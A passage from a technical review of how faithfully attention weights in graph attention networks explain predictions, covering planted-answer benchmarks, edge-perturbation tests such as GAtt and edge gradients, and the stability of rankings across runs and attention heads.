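Most of the text experiments had no correct answer to compare attention with. Researchers can create one by building graphs in which the label depends on a particular node or group of nodes. They train a network on them without marking which nodes matter, then check whether those nodes get high attention weights. The usual score is an AUROC, which here measures how reliably the nodes or edges that determine the label get higher weights than the rest. The main tests of attention date from 2019 to 2021, and those that involved a GAT used the original version with static attention.

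### Counting green nodes and triangles

*Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Knyazev, Taylor and Amer, 2019) uses three tasks. In the simplest, every node is red, green or blue, and the network has to count the green ones. The correct attention is an equal share for each green node and zero for the others. The second task is to count triangles, and a node's correct share depends on how many triangles it belongs to. The third is to recognise handwritten digits from graphs of up to 75 image patches, where the correct attention is equal for all patches that are not blank.

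Their attention gives each node one weight for the whole graph, and the network discards nodes whose weight is below a threshold. This is closer to the graph pooling in some of the brain studies that Chan and colleagues reviewed than to a GAT's coefficients on edges.

Knyazev and colleagues trained the attention in three ways. One used only the labels, as medical studies do. Another added a penalty for departing from the correct attention. The third replaced the correct attention with deletion scores, which a researcher can calculate without knowing the answer:

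$$\alpha_i^{WS} = \frac{|y_i - y|}{\sum_j |y_j - y|}$$

Here $y$ is the prediction for the whole graph and $y_i$ is the prediction after removing node $i$. The predictions come from a separate network of the same design but without attention. The table shows results for their strongest type of network. The AUROCs in the "no attention" column are for the deletion scores.

| Task and measure | No attention | Attention trained on labels only | Attention trained on deletion scores | Attention trained on the correct answer |
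|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, AUROC | 0.998 | 0.67 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Colours, accuracy on ordinary graphs | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Colours, accuracy on larger graphs with new colours | 15% | 11% | 73% | 75% |
| Triangles, AUROC | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Triangles, accuracy on larger graphs | 30% | 26% | 30% | 48% |
| Digits, AUROC | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.965 | 1.00 |
| Digits, accuracy on noisy images | 80% | 80% | 89% | 92% |

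Correct attention helped most on graphs unlike those in training. With another type of network, it raised accuracy on the hardest colour graphs from 26% to 89%. But training on labels alone rarely produced correct attention. On the colour task, the AUROC of 0.67 is an average over 100 runs with a standard deviation of 0.31, so some runs ranked the green nodes well and others did worse than chance. Deleting nodes from the graphs given to a network without attention identified the green ones almost perfectly.

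The difference between runs came mainly from the random starting values. On the colour task, the attention mechanism starts with one random number per colour, and it succeeded only if these numbers already favoured green. Knyazev and colleagues never saw a network recover from a bad start. They explain this with the gradient that training uses to adjust the network's other parameters $w$:

$$\frac{\partial Z_i}{\partial w} = \alpha_i\, \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial w}$$

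Here $f_i$ is the node's features and $Z_i$ is those features after weighting. A node with a small initial weight has little influence on training, so the network learns to use the nodes that started with larger weights. A GAT also multiplies each message by a coefficient, so similar feedback could occur there, but it is probably weaker because a GAT does not discard nodes.

Good starting values also become rarer as nodes get more features. Knyazev and colleagues counted starting values as good if their cosine similarity to the ideal values was above 0.5. A random direction meets this condition 25% of the time with three features and about 2% with 16.

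High accuracy did not guarantee correct attention. One network that kept a fixed share of the nodes got every ordinary colour graph right, but its attention had an AUROC of 0.79. That AUROC also covers the larger graphs, where the network mostly failed, so its attention may have been better on the ordinary ones.

Researchers can also train attention on deletion scores with real data. On three collections of protein and collaboration graphs, this raised accuracy by 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points over attention trained on labels alone. The resulting attention adds little as an explanation, because a researcher who has the deletion scores can report them directly.

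### Attention as a baseline for other methods

*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) tested the attention coefficients of a GAT. One of its graphs was a random network of 300 nodes, a few of them highly connected hubs, with 80 "houses" attached. Each house was a square of four nodes with a fifth as the roof. The task was to predict whether a node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside one. For a node in a house, the correct explanation is the edges of that house. The other graphs contained planted rings or grids, or combined two networks with houses.

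The GNNExplainer paper used attention as a baseline for its method, which searches for a small part of the graph that preserves a trained network's prediction. The method gives each edge an adjustable weight between 0 and 1 and penalizes the total, which pushes down the weights of edges that the prediction does not need.

| Graph | Attention | Gradient | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houses on a random network | 0.815 | 0.882 | 0.925 |
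| Houses in two joined networks, with node features | 0.739 | 0.750 | 0.836 |
| Six-node rings on a tree | 0.824 | 0.905 | 0.948 |
| 3-by-3 grids on a tree | 0.612 | 0.667 | 0.875 |

Attention scored lowest on all four graphs. If the scores are AUROCs, as the description suggests, its score on the grids is not far above chance. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because the attention weights came from a separately trained GAT, while the other two methods explained a different network.

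The attention scores may also be weak evidence of what a GAT can learn, because three of the four graphs had no node features. If every node starts with the same features, all messages are identical and the weights have no effect. A standard GAT then cannot distinguish a house from its surroundings, and each coefficient is 1 divided by the number of neighbours. Unless the software gave nodes some other input, such as their degree, these attention scores measured only degree. That would fit the results, since nodes in a house have few connections compared with the hubs of the random network, so their edges get larger coefficients. Nodes in a grid have two to four connections and most branching points of the tree have three, so degree hardly separates them.

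Ying and colleagues also object that an edge has the same coefficient whichever node's prediction is being explained, although the edge may matter for one node and not for another. They averaged the coefficients over layers. Shin, Li and colleagues later used the tree of messages behind each prediction to derive separate attention scores for it (*Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*). The objection matters less for a biomarker ranking, which is meant to be a single list.

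### Molecules with known active parts

Molecules make more realistic test graphs, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. In *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect a benzene ring, or combinations such as fluoride together with a carbonyl group. The atoms in those groups are the correct explanation. To score atoms by attention, they used a GAT with one head and split each edge's weight equally between its two atoms.

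They report that attention "performed poorly", but add that they tried only one way of turning it into an attribution. The best results came from class activation mapping, which multiplies each node's final features by the output weights, and from integrated gradients. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients as the input moves from a neutral baseline to its actual value, and multiplies the sum by the size of that change. Most methods did worse on GATs than on other networks, which makes it harder to use them to check attention.

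Rao, Zheng and Yang (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, added harder tasks. For toxicity, the correct answers were fragments that chemists regard as warning signs (12 for liver damage and 46 for mutations). The paper compared six methods, including attention. Integrated gradients and a simpler method that multiplies the gradient by the input generally did best. Rao and colleagues attribute this to the direct link between these two methods and the predicted property, which attention lacks.

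| Task | Accuracy measure | GAT | Best of the other three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-membered ring | AUROC | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| Benzene ring | AUROC | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| Liver toxicity (three classes) | Share correct | 0.381 | 0.432 |
| Mutagenicity | AUROC | 0.852 | 0.866 |
| Inhibition of the enzyme CYP450 | AUROC | 0.564 | 0.618 |

On the liver toxicity task, the GAT was right for 38.1% of the compounds. Always guessing the largest class would be right for about 39%, so the GAT had learned almost nothing useful. Yet the explanations agreed with the warning fragments at accuracies of 0.835 to 0.938 across networks and methods. This probably means that explanations can score well on this task even when the network has learned little, although Rao and colleagues take it as evidence that the networks had detected the relationship between structure and toxicity.

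All methods did poorly on "property cliffs", pairs of similar molecules with very different effects. F1 scores for finding the small structural change responsible ranged from 0.104 to 0.294. Finding a change in one gene that switches a phenotype would be a comparable problem.

### Planted genes and pathways

Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, designed graphs that resemble signals in gene networks. They compared GNNExplainer and integrated gradients with saliency (the plain gradient) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the prediction back through the layers and divides it among the inputs. Their networks had no attention layers, so they did not test attention.

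Each graph had 8 to 12 nodes with one value each, representing gene activity. The label depended on one of four signals:

- In the "needle" graphs, it depended on a single gene.
- In the "hub" graphs, it depended on a central gene and its neighbours, with the score $0.5\,x_{\text{hub}} + 1.2 \sum_n x_n$, so the neighbours counted for more.
- In the "pathway" graphs, it depended on the average of five connected genes.
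- In the "cascade" graphs, it depended on a chain of five genes with weights rising from 0.5 to 1.5.

The networks classified all test graphs correctly in the main comparison. The table shows the share of total attribution that each method gave to the planted genes, averaged over 20 test graphs. The second column shows the share those genes would get if a method spread its attribution evenly over all genes.

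| Signal | Even spread | Saliency | Integrated gradients | GNNExplainer | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | 0.125 | 0.274 | 0.649 | 0.167 | 0.651 |
| Hub | Depends on the number of neighbours | 0.772 | 0.930 | 0.676 | 0.924 |
| Pathway | 0.417 | 0.461 | 0.727 | 0.495 | 0.718 |
| Cascade | 0.417 | 0.496 | 0.776 | 0.482 | 0.774 |

For pathways and cascades, saliency and GNNExplainer did little better than spreading importance evenly. But saliency ranked the needle first in all 20 graphs, while integrated gradients and LRP did so in only 14. The best method therefore depends on both the signal and the measure. Higgins and colleagues suggest that GNNExplainer finds a set of genes that is sufficient for the prediction but may not include the whole pathway.

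Integrated gradients may have had an advantage because it multiplies gradients by the input. In the hub graphs, the neighbours had values near 2 or −2, while the background noise had a standard deviation of 0.3. Ranking genes by absolute value would have found most of the planted genes without a network. Real disease genes may not stand out so clearly.

The methods also disagreed on real data. Higgins and colleagues trained a network to distinguish breast tumours from normal tissue and examined the top 100 genes from each method. Integrated gradients pointed mainly to protein production, saliency to nerve signalling, and LRP to the breakdown of foreign substances. A combined ranking highlighted pathways more familiar from cancer research, which makes it more plausible but does not show that it faithfully reflects how the network classifies tissue.

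These results limit what comparing attention with another method can show about attention. If attention and GNNExplainer disagree about a pathway, GNNExplainer may have missed it. Agreement can also mislead. Genes' hub scores based on integrated gradients had a rank correlation of 0.72 with their degree, and summed attention also tends to rise with degree, so the two could agree for that reason alone.

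Agreement among methods is more useful when independent evidence is available to test it. *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs' Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions* (Mahindran, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four attribution methods on networks that predict which drugs bind to which proteins. The methods agreed only modestly, but for one class of drugs, up to 76% of the atoms in their consensus lay within 2 ångströms of the binding pocket in three-dimensional structures.

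### When the network finds another route

A planted answer describes how the researchers made the labels, but the network may predict them in another way. A faithful explanation would then not match the planted answer. Faber and colleagues raised this objection in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). *GraphFramEx* (2022) lists five methods for their study, and attention is not among them, but the argument applies equally to attention.

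For example, *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that in the houses of Ying and colleagues, the square or the triangle alone predicts a node's label nearly as well as the whole house. A network that detects only triangles could therefore classify the nodes well. An explanation that highlights only the triangle would be faithful to that network but score lower because the test expects the whole house.

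The needle graphs may be another example. Higgins and colleagues' network applies the same operations to every node and averages the results. The planted gene has a large positive or negative value, and the other seven have small random ones. The network's output could therefore depend on whether overall activity is high or low, without the network learning which gene matters. It would then respond to a change in any gene, and a saliency map that spread attribution widely would be correct.

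*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that a network may predict poorly because it relies on something else, as may have happened in the liver task. It also warns that a random node or edge can match the planted answer in some existing benchmarks. In a separate comparison of LRP variants, Higgins and colleagues used a less accurate network, which classified only 80% of the needle graphs correctly. The version of LRP from the main comparison ranked the planted gene first in 27% of those graphs, down from 70% in the main comparison. The drop may be due as much to what the less accurate network had learned as to a failure of LRP.

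Careful dataset design can rule out some shortcuts. For tasks that require two chemical groups, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues used equal numbers of molecules with both groups, only the first, only the second, and neither. A network that detects only one group then makes many errors, so high accuracy is good evidence that the network uses both. The network could still recognise each group from only a few of that group's atoms.

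They also ran a test that deliberately changed what the network relied on. The labels depended on one chemical group, but they made a second group accompany it more and more often in the training data. In their example, accuracy then fell on molecules with the first group but not the second, which confirmed that the network had come to rely on the second. A faithful explanation should increasingly highlight both groups, and class activation mapping and integrated gradients consistently did so. This test answers the objection better than a fixed planted answer does because it checks the network's behaviour as well as the explanation.

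*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* proposes searching for the smallest pattern that predicts a network's output and using that as the correct answer. This would replace the house pattern with a square or triangle if either alone predicts the output. But if two patterns always occur together, the search cannot show which one the network uses.

There is also evidence that the objection does not invalidate every benchmark. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) scored explanations with the two tests described earlier, removing the highlighted part or keeping only that part. On the planted houses, the planted rings and a set of mutagenic molecules, the methods' scores correlated strongly with how well they matched the known answer. The poor results for attention on such graphs are therefore still some evidence against attention as an explanation.

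A good result would apply only to signals like the planted ones. Higgins and colleagues used graphs with at most 12 nodes, whereas the Alzheimer's network of Teji and colleagues has 11,229 genes. A more realistic test would keep a study's network and patient measurements but assign artificial diagnoses that depend on a few chosen genes. After training a GAT on these diagnoses, researchers could check how high the chosen genes rank by attention. Repeating this with genes of high and low degree would show whether attention can identify poorly connected genes.

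## Perturbation tests of whether predictions depend on attended edges

Medical data rarely show which edges truly matter, but researchers can still test a trained network by weakening or removing one edge at a time and recording how much the prediction changes. If the edges with the most attention cause the largest changes, the attention ranking is faithful to the model in this sense, whether or not the model has learned anything about the disease. The result depends on how researchers weaken an edge and how they combine coefficients from different layers.

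### Three ways to take away an edge

The simplest version is called occlusion. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, define the occlusion score of the edge between $i$ and $j$ as

$$\text{Occ}_v(i,j) = \Phi(v;\,G) - \Phi(v;\,G \setminus (i,j))$$

Here $\Phi(v;\,G)$ is the network's output for node $v$ on the graph $G$, and the second term is its output after the edge is removed. Researchers can repeat this for every edge and correlate the effects with the attribution scores. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes a "characterization score" that combines the two erasure tests described earlier, removing the top-ranked edges and keeping only those edges. The score is high only if both results are good.

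Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, distinguish two ways to "remove" an edge. The first deletes it from the graph and recomputes everything that depends on the graph, including the other attention coefficients. The second keeps the edge and its coefficient but blocks the message. Shin and colleagues use a third method, which keeps the edge but sets its raw score to zero before the softmax.

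The three methods can even produce effects in opposite directions. In the earlier worked example, gene A had an output of 1.59. The table shows how this output changes when we apply each method to one of gene A's three edges.

| Edge to | Attention coefficient | Delete the edge | Block the message | Set the raw score to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.693 | −0.93 | −1.39 | −0.72 |
| C | 0.255 | +0.20 | −0.26 | +0.15 |
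| D | 0.052 | +0.14 | +0.05 | −0.01 |

Blocking the message from gene C lowers the output, because that message contributed 0.255. Deleting C's edge raises the output, because most of C's share of attention then goes to B, whose message is larger. Di Mauro and colleagues prove that deletion and blocking always give the same result in networks that add up messages with fixed weights. The results can differ in a GAT because deleting one edge changes the coefficients of the others.

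### Graphs unlike those in training

The main objection to deleting edges is that it can create graphs unlike any in the training data. Deleting a bond from a molecule, for example, can leave a chemically impossible structure. If the prediction changes, the edge may have mattered, or the network may just handle unfamiliar graphs badly. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) makes this point about fidelity scores in general, and therefore relies mainly on comparison with human annotations. Blocking messages doesn't fully avoid the problem, because it can produce internal values that never occurred in training.

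How far deleting an edge takes a graph from the training data depends on the dataset. In the autism study by Kelly and colleagues, each person had a different brain graph, so a graph with one edge fewer would not be unusual. If all patients share one gene network and differ only in gene activity, the training data may contain no graph without that edge. Deleting many edges at once takes either kind of graph further from the training data.

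One remedy is to retrain the network on graphs with edges removed, as the GInX-Eval method does. But the retrained network is a different model from the one researchers wanted to explain.

Shin and colleagues set the raw score to zero to weaken the edge without removing it. They chose not to set the coefficient itself to zero, because the remaining coefficients would no longer add up to 1, which cannot happen when the network runs normally.

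This approach also has a weakness, because setting a raw score to zero can increase the attention on an edge. In the table, the raw score for D was −0.1, so setting it to zero slightly increases the attention on D, from 0.052 to 0.057. The effect can be much larger, as in the earlier example where two neighbours got 0.5 each whether their raw scores were both 5 or both −5. Setting one score to zero reduces that neighbour's share to 0.007 in the first case and increases it to 0.993 in the second. Whether the test weakens or strengthens an edge can therefore depend on the overall level of the scores, which the softmax normally discards.

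### Following the weights to the target

Shin and colleagues argue that attention did poorly in earlier tests because researchers averaged the coefficients over layers. Their alternative, GAtt, starts from the computation tree, which shows every route by which information reaches the node whose prediction is being explained. That node is the root, and its children are its neighbours and a copy of itself. Each child branches in the same way, and the tree has one level below the root for each layer of the network. Information moves from the bottom of the tree up to the root.

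The same edge can appear in the tree several times. In one of the paper's examples, a two-layer GAT makes a prediction for node 27, which has node 40 as a neighbour. Information from node 40 can reach node 27 in the second layer, or it can arrive in the first layer and stay there through the second, because each node counts as its own neighbour. The edge from node 70 to node 40, two steps away, appears only once, at the bottom of the tree.

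For each appearance, GAtt multiplies the edge's coefficient by all the later coefficients on the way to the target, and it then adds up the results. If $\alpha^{(m)}_{ij}$ is the weight that node $i$ gives to node $j$ in layer $m$, and $A^{(m)}$ is the matrix of these weights, the score of the edge from $j$ to $i$ for target $v$ in a network with $L$ layers is

$$\phi^{v}_{ij} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \left[A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(m+1)}\right]_{vi}\, \alpha^{(m)}_{ij}$$

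The product in brackets sums over all paths from node $i$ to the target through the later layers. No weights follow the last layer, so its bracket is 1 if $i$ is the target and 0 otherwise.

In the example, the edge from node 40 to node 27 has a weight of 0.25 in the second layer and 0.9 in the first. The first-layer message then has to pass through node 27's weight for itself, which is also 0.25. The score is therefore

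$$0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.475$$

Averaging the two layers would give 0.575. The difference from GAtt is larger for distant edges. Suppose the edge from node 70 to node 40 had a weight of 0.9 in both layers, and the edge from node 40 to node 27 had a weight of 0.25. The average for the edge from node 70 to node 40 would be 0.9, but GAtt gives $0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.225$. The average includes the second-layer weight, although what node 40 receives in the second layer cannot reach node 27.

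Keicher and colleagues multiplied the matrices of two layers in a similar way for their COVID-19 patients, but they scored pairs of patients rather than edges. Both methods use the existing weights without retraining. GAtt scored edges for 10,000 target nodes in about 15 minutes, while GNNExplainer took more than eight hours.

A node's GAtt scores always add up to the number of layers, because each layer contributes exactly 1. The scores, like the attention coefficients, therefore cannot show that no edge matters.

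### Results for GAT and GATv2

Shin and colleagues tested GAtt on four citation graphs and three small graphs of university web pages, using networks with a single attention head. They picked 100 random target nodes in each graph. For every edge that could affect a target, they set the raw attention score to zero and measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell. The table shows how this drop correlated with the attribution scores in two-layer networks.

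| Graph | GAT, GAtt | GAT, averaged attention | GATv2, GAtt | GATv2, averaged attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Citeseer | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Pubmed | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Citation graph with 169,343 papers | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Cornell web pages | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Texas web pages | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Wisconsin web pages | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

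For GAT, the improvement is large on every graph. Both scores come from the same trained network and coefficients, so averaging across layers discarded information about how the network makes its predictions. This weakens earlier negative results for averaged attention, such as those of Ying and colleagues. It is also a reason to distrust published rankings based on coefficients averaged or summed over layers, which many medical studies use.

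For GATv2, however, even GAtt is only weakly related to the loss of confidence. GAT and GATv2 both classified about 82% to 83% of papers correctly on Cora, so poor training doesn't explain the weak relationship there. Shin and colleagues attribute the difference to GAT's static attention, which they argue makes its weights behave more predictably. Two versions of Kim and Oh's SuperGAT also had low correlations on Cora, 0.13 and 0.17.

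The test may also be less suitable for GATv2. In a GAT, LeakyReLU shrinks negative raw scores just before the softmax. GATv2 applies LeakyReLU earlier, so raw scores can more easily be far below zero. Setting such a score to zero could greatly strengthen an edge that had almost no attention. The prediction might then change a lot for an edge with a low GAtt score, which would lower the correlation. Repeating the test with deletion or blocked messages would show whether this happened.

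GATv2 does better on whether the attribution identifies the edges that change the predicted class, which Shin and colleagues consider the most important measure in practice. On Cora, GAtt's AUROC for this was 0.98 with GAT and 0.96 with GATv2, compared with 0.73 and 0.62 for averaged attention. But these figures may rest on very few edges. Random scores should have an AUROC of about 0.5, but on Pubmed with GATv2 they had 0.13, which suggests that hardly any edges changed a prediction.

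A biomarker study usually reports a ranking, so rank correlations also matter. For the two-layer GAT on Cora, Kendall's τ between the attribution and the loss of confidence was 0.71 for GAtt and −0.18 for averaged attention. On the graph with 169,343 papers, τ was only 0.20 for GAtt, although the ordinary correlation was 0.78. A few edges with large effects probably account for the high ordinary correlation, and GAtt ordered the remaining edges much less well.

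### Planted paths and houses

Shin and colleagues also tested three-layer networks on two graphs for which the correct explanations were known. One was the graph of planted houses that Ying and colleagues had used, with each node's degree added as an input feature to help the network distinguish nodes. The other was a random network of 5,000 nodes in which a few were "infected". The task was to predict each node's distance from the nearest infected node, and the correct explanation was the path between them.

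| Network and graph | GAtt | Averaged attention | GNNExplainer | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, houses | 0.959 | 0.798 | 0.892 | 0.956 |
| GAT, infection | 0.998 | 0.879 | 0.927 | 0.824 |
| GATv2, houses | 0.962 | 0.788 | 0.932 | 0.963 |
| GATv2, infection | 0.863 | 0.472 | 0.761 | 0.771 |

The values are AUROCs for finding the correct edges. With GAtt, attention matches or beats the other two methods on both graphs. This is the best evidence so far that attention coefficients can contain a correct explanation. On the infection graph, GATv2 classified 99.9% of nodes correctly and GAT 92.7%, so lower accuracy does not explain the drop in AUROC from GAT to GATv2.

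Part of GAtt's success may come from favouring edges close to the target. In both graphs the correct edges are near the target by design, and Shin and colleagues note that GAtt strongly emphasises the nearest edges even within a house. A ranking by distance alone would be a useful comparison.

### How much comes from the learned weights

Shin and colleagues also tested a simpler version of GAtt that adds up an edge's coefficients wherever the edge appears in the tree, without multiplying coefficients along the path. On the Cora citation graph, this version had a correlation of 0.77 in a two-layer GAT, compared with 0.85 for the full method and 0.18 for averaging. Much of the gain over averaging therefore comes from accounting for where and how often an edge appears, which depends on the graph and not on what the network has learned. Multiplying along the path mattered more with three layers,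 where the simpler version fell to 0.64 and the full method reached 0.86.

Shin and colleagues did not compare GAtt with a version that uses equal weights. Trained attention is close to uniform on Cora, so this version might do nearly as well. If it did, the correlation of 0.85 would mainly reflect the structure of the graph. In three-layer GATs with four heads, keeping only one head per layer made almost no difference to the correlation, whichever heads were kept. Near-uniform attention in every head would also produce this result.

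Most of the experiments also differ from medical practice. In citation graphs, the network classifies single nodes, and GAtt gives each edge a separate score for each target node, whereas a brain study usually classifies the whole graph. Shin and colleagues extended GAtt to whole-graph classification by adding up each edge's scores over all target nodes. On a set of molecules, GAtt had an AUROC of 0.87 for identifying edges that change the prediction, while averaged attention scored 0.47, slightly worse than chance. On graphs of contacts between hospital staff and patients, the two were close, at 0.60 for GAtt and 0.57 for averaged attention.

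In a deeper network with three layers, going from one head to eight also lowered GAtt's correlation from 0.86 to 0.70 on Cora and from 0.85 to 0.60 on Pubmed. The autism network of Kelly and colleagues has eight heads and seven layers, so the single-head results may overstate how well GAtt would work there.

GAtt consists of attention weights, and the test changes those same weights. A strong correlation therefore shows that the network's output depends on how it distributes attention, but not what would happen if a gene's activity changed or a connection between brain regions disappeared.

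Di Mauro and colleagues found evidence that this kind of match between method and test matters. They used integrated gradients to build two edge rankings, one based on deleting edges and the other on blocking messages, and scored each ranking with both types of removal. Each ranking did better when the test matched its construction in nine of 11 combinations of dataset and network, including all three with GATv2. They did not test attention weights as an explanation, but GAtt may benefit from a similar match.

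### What the gradient adds

Removing edges one by one is slow because a brain graph can have thousands, and each removal needs a separate run. Edge gradients are much faster to compute. Each edge gets an adjustable weight, normally 1, and the gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in that weight. He et al. prove that in a network without nonlinear steps, the gradient for an edge in a single layer equals the full effect of removing it from that layer.

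Their formula also clarifies what GAtt leaves out. If we hold the attention weights fixed and ignore the nonlinear steps, the contribution of the edge from $j$ to $i$ in layer $m$ is

$$C^{(m)}_{ij} = \underbrace{\left[A^{(L)} \cdots A^{(m+1)}\right]_{vi}\, \alpha^{(m)}_{ij}}_{\text{GAtt's term for this layer}} \; \times \; \underbrace{W^{(L)} \cdots W^{(m)}\, h^{(m-1)}_j}_{\text{the message as it reaches the output}}$$

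GAtt includes only the first factor. Like the attention coefficients, it does not account for the message's size or direction, but it does account for the route the message takes. The gradient includes both factors.

He and colleagues trained GATs and two kinds of network without attention, with one to five layers, and report that gradients and occlusion within a layer were similar in practice too. They did not include attention weights in the comparison. When a network classified whole graphs, the gradients of almost all edges changed sign as the edge's weight went from 1 to 0. This matters for brain studies because the gradient at full weight can then have the wrong sign, so removing the edge is the safer test.

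He and colleagues show that GNNExplainer largely follows the sign of the edge gradients, keeping edges that support the prediction and dropping the rest. It therefore ignores much of the information about how strongly each edge affects the prediction, and it does not separate evidence against the prediction from irrelevant edges. This may be part of the reason when attention and GNNExplainer disagree.

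### Broader tests of faithfulness

In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) compared eight explanation methods on ten tasks, generating about two million explanations for two-layer GATs and two-layer networks without attention. They did not include attention among the eight methods, and it would not have met their requirement that a method score node features as well as edges.

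Their measure of faithfulness, called pertinence, would nevertheless suit attention rankings. It removes edges in ranked order, then in many random orders, and counts how often the ranked order lowers the output more after the same number of removals. A value of about 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, although ties count against the ranking and can lower the value. For node classification, integrated gradients scored 0.87, the gradient multiplied by the input scored 0.86, and GNNExplainer scored only 0.54. An attention study that reports a drop in accuracy after deleting the edges with the highest attention needs the same comparison with random edges, because deleting any edges may lower accuracy.

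In *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025) tested attention in GATv2 networks that they trained to control teams of three to five simulated robots. Every robot could communicate with every other. Each network had only one attention layer, so they didn't need to combine coefficients across layers. They weighted the edges by their attention coefficients and compared the resulting output with the original output and with the output when each edge had a weight of 1 minus its coefficient. Attention did worse than GNNExplainer on this measure, but the two were about equal on a separate measure of how well the weighted graph reproduced the original output.

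Kailas and colleagues then added a penalty during training that made attention less uniform:

$$\lambda H(\alpha), \qquad H(\alpha) = -\sum_i \alpha_i \log \alpha_i$$

The entropy $H$ is highest when all coefficients are equal, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. After this change, attention outperformed GNNExplainer on both measures, and the robots did their tasks almost as well overall.

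Some of this improvement may come from how the first measure works. With five equal coefficients, the explanation keeps each edge at a weight of 0.2, while its opposite keeps each at 0.8 and so stays closer to the original graph. Uniform attention therefore scores badly even if all five edges are equally important, and concentrating the coefficients automatically improves the score. The penalty also changes the model by pushing it towards a short list of genes. This might suit a disease with one or two decisive genes, but it would happen even if hundreds each contributed a little.

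## Stability across training runs, attention heads, folds and altered graphs

A perturbation test examines only one trained network. Retraining the same network from different random starting values, or without a few of the patients, may change how it ranks the genes even when it predicts just as well. A ranking that varies this way reflects the training run rather than the disease. On the colour task of Knyazev and colleagues, for example, the starting values largely determined whether the network attended to the right nodes.

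### Measures of agreement and the level expected by chance

The simplest measure is top-k overlap, the share of items that two lists of length $k$ have in common. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, write it as

$$V_k(x, x') = \frac{|T_k(x) \cap T_k(x')|}{k}$$

where $T_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked items in ranking $x$. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared items by the number of different items in both lists together. If two top-20 lists share ten genes, their overlap is 10/20 = 0.5 and their Jaccard index is 10/30 = 0.33.

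Rank correlations such as Kendall's τ or Spearman's ρ compare the rankings of all genes. Two runs can therefore correlate well because they rank hundreds of unimportant genes similarly, even if they differ in the top 20 genes that a study would publish.

Two random lists of $k$ items from a pool of $n$ share $k^2/n$ items on average, so the overlap expected by chance depends heavily on the size of the pool. For top-20 lists from 300 genes, it is 20 × 20 / 300 = 1.3 genes, and fewer than one in 100 random pairs share five or more.

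| Length of list and pool | Items shared by chance | Chance overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 6,670 connections (116 brain regions) | 0.06 | 0.3% |
| 50 of 3,000 genes | 0.8 | 2% |
| 20 of 300 genes | 1.3 | 7% |
| 10 of 29 pathways | 3.4 | 34% |
| 200 of 450 genes | 89 | 44% |

The last row roughly matches the breast cancer study by Tan and colleagues, whose top 200 came from a graph of about 450 genes and other measurements. If two training runs shared 100 of their top 200, the overlap would be 0.5, but that is only 11 more than expected by chance.

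Random lists are also a weak baseline for attention, because both training runs use the same graph. If attention is uniform, ranking genes by the sum of the coefficients they receive gives the same list every time, and the overlap is 1. A more informative comparison would retrain the network several times on shuffled diagnoses and measure how well the resulting rankings agree. If they agree as well as the rankings from the real diagnoses, the stability comes from the graph or the method.

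### Two equally important heads in a Parkinson's model

Rankings can differ within a single trained network. In *Multimodal Brain Connectomics-Based Prediction of Parkinson's Disease Using Graph Attention Networks*, Safai, Vakharia and colleagues (2022) trained a GAT to distinguish 75 people with Parkinson's disease from 34 healthy people. Each brain was a graph of 86 regions, with edges for nerve-fibre connections estimated from diffusion MRI. Each region had 24 features describing its anatomy and its place in the structural and functional networks. The first layer had six attention heads and the second had one.

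To find out which heads mattered, Safai and colleagues masked the attention weights of one head at a time and measured the fall in accuracy:

| Head | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy when masked | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Heads 5 and 6 tie as the most important but highlight different regions, so someone who reported only the top head could publish either set. Head 5 emphasises frontal, temporal and supplementary motor areas, while head 6 emphasises links between the cerebellum and the cortex, with prominent roles for the left cerebellum, the right pallidum and the precuneus.

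Other evidence from the same network does not settle the choice between heads. A gradient analysis highlighted the cerebellum, precuneus, frontal pole, pallidum and ventral diencephalon, a result closer to that of head 6, but the attention pattern in the second layer resembled that of head 5.

Separate heads allow a network to use several kinds of information at once, so two heads could list different regions and both be correct. But masking a head's weights removes all its messages, so the test shows that accuracy depends on the head but does not show that it depends on the regions with the most attention. A head that weighted every region equally could produce the same fall in accuracy. The six falls add up to 1.30, more than the maximum possible fall of 1, so the heads do not contribute separately.

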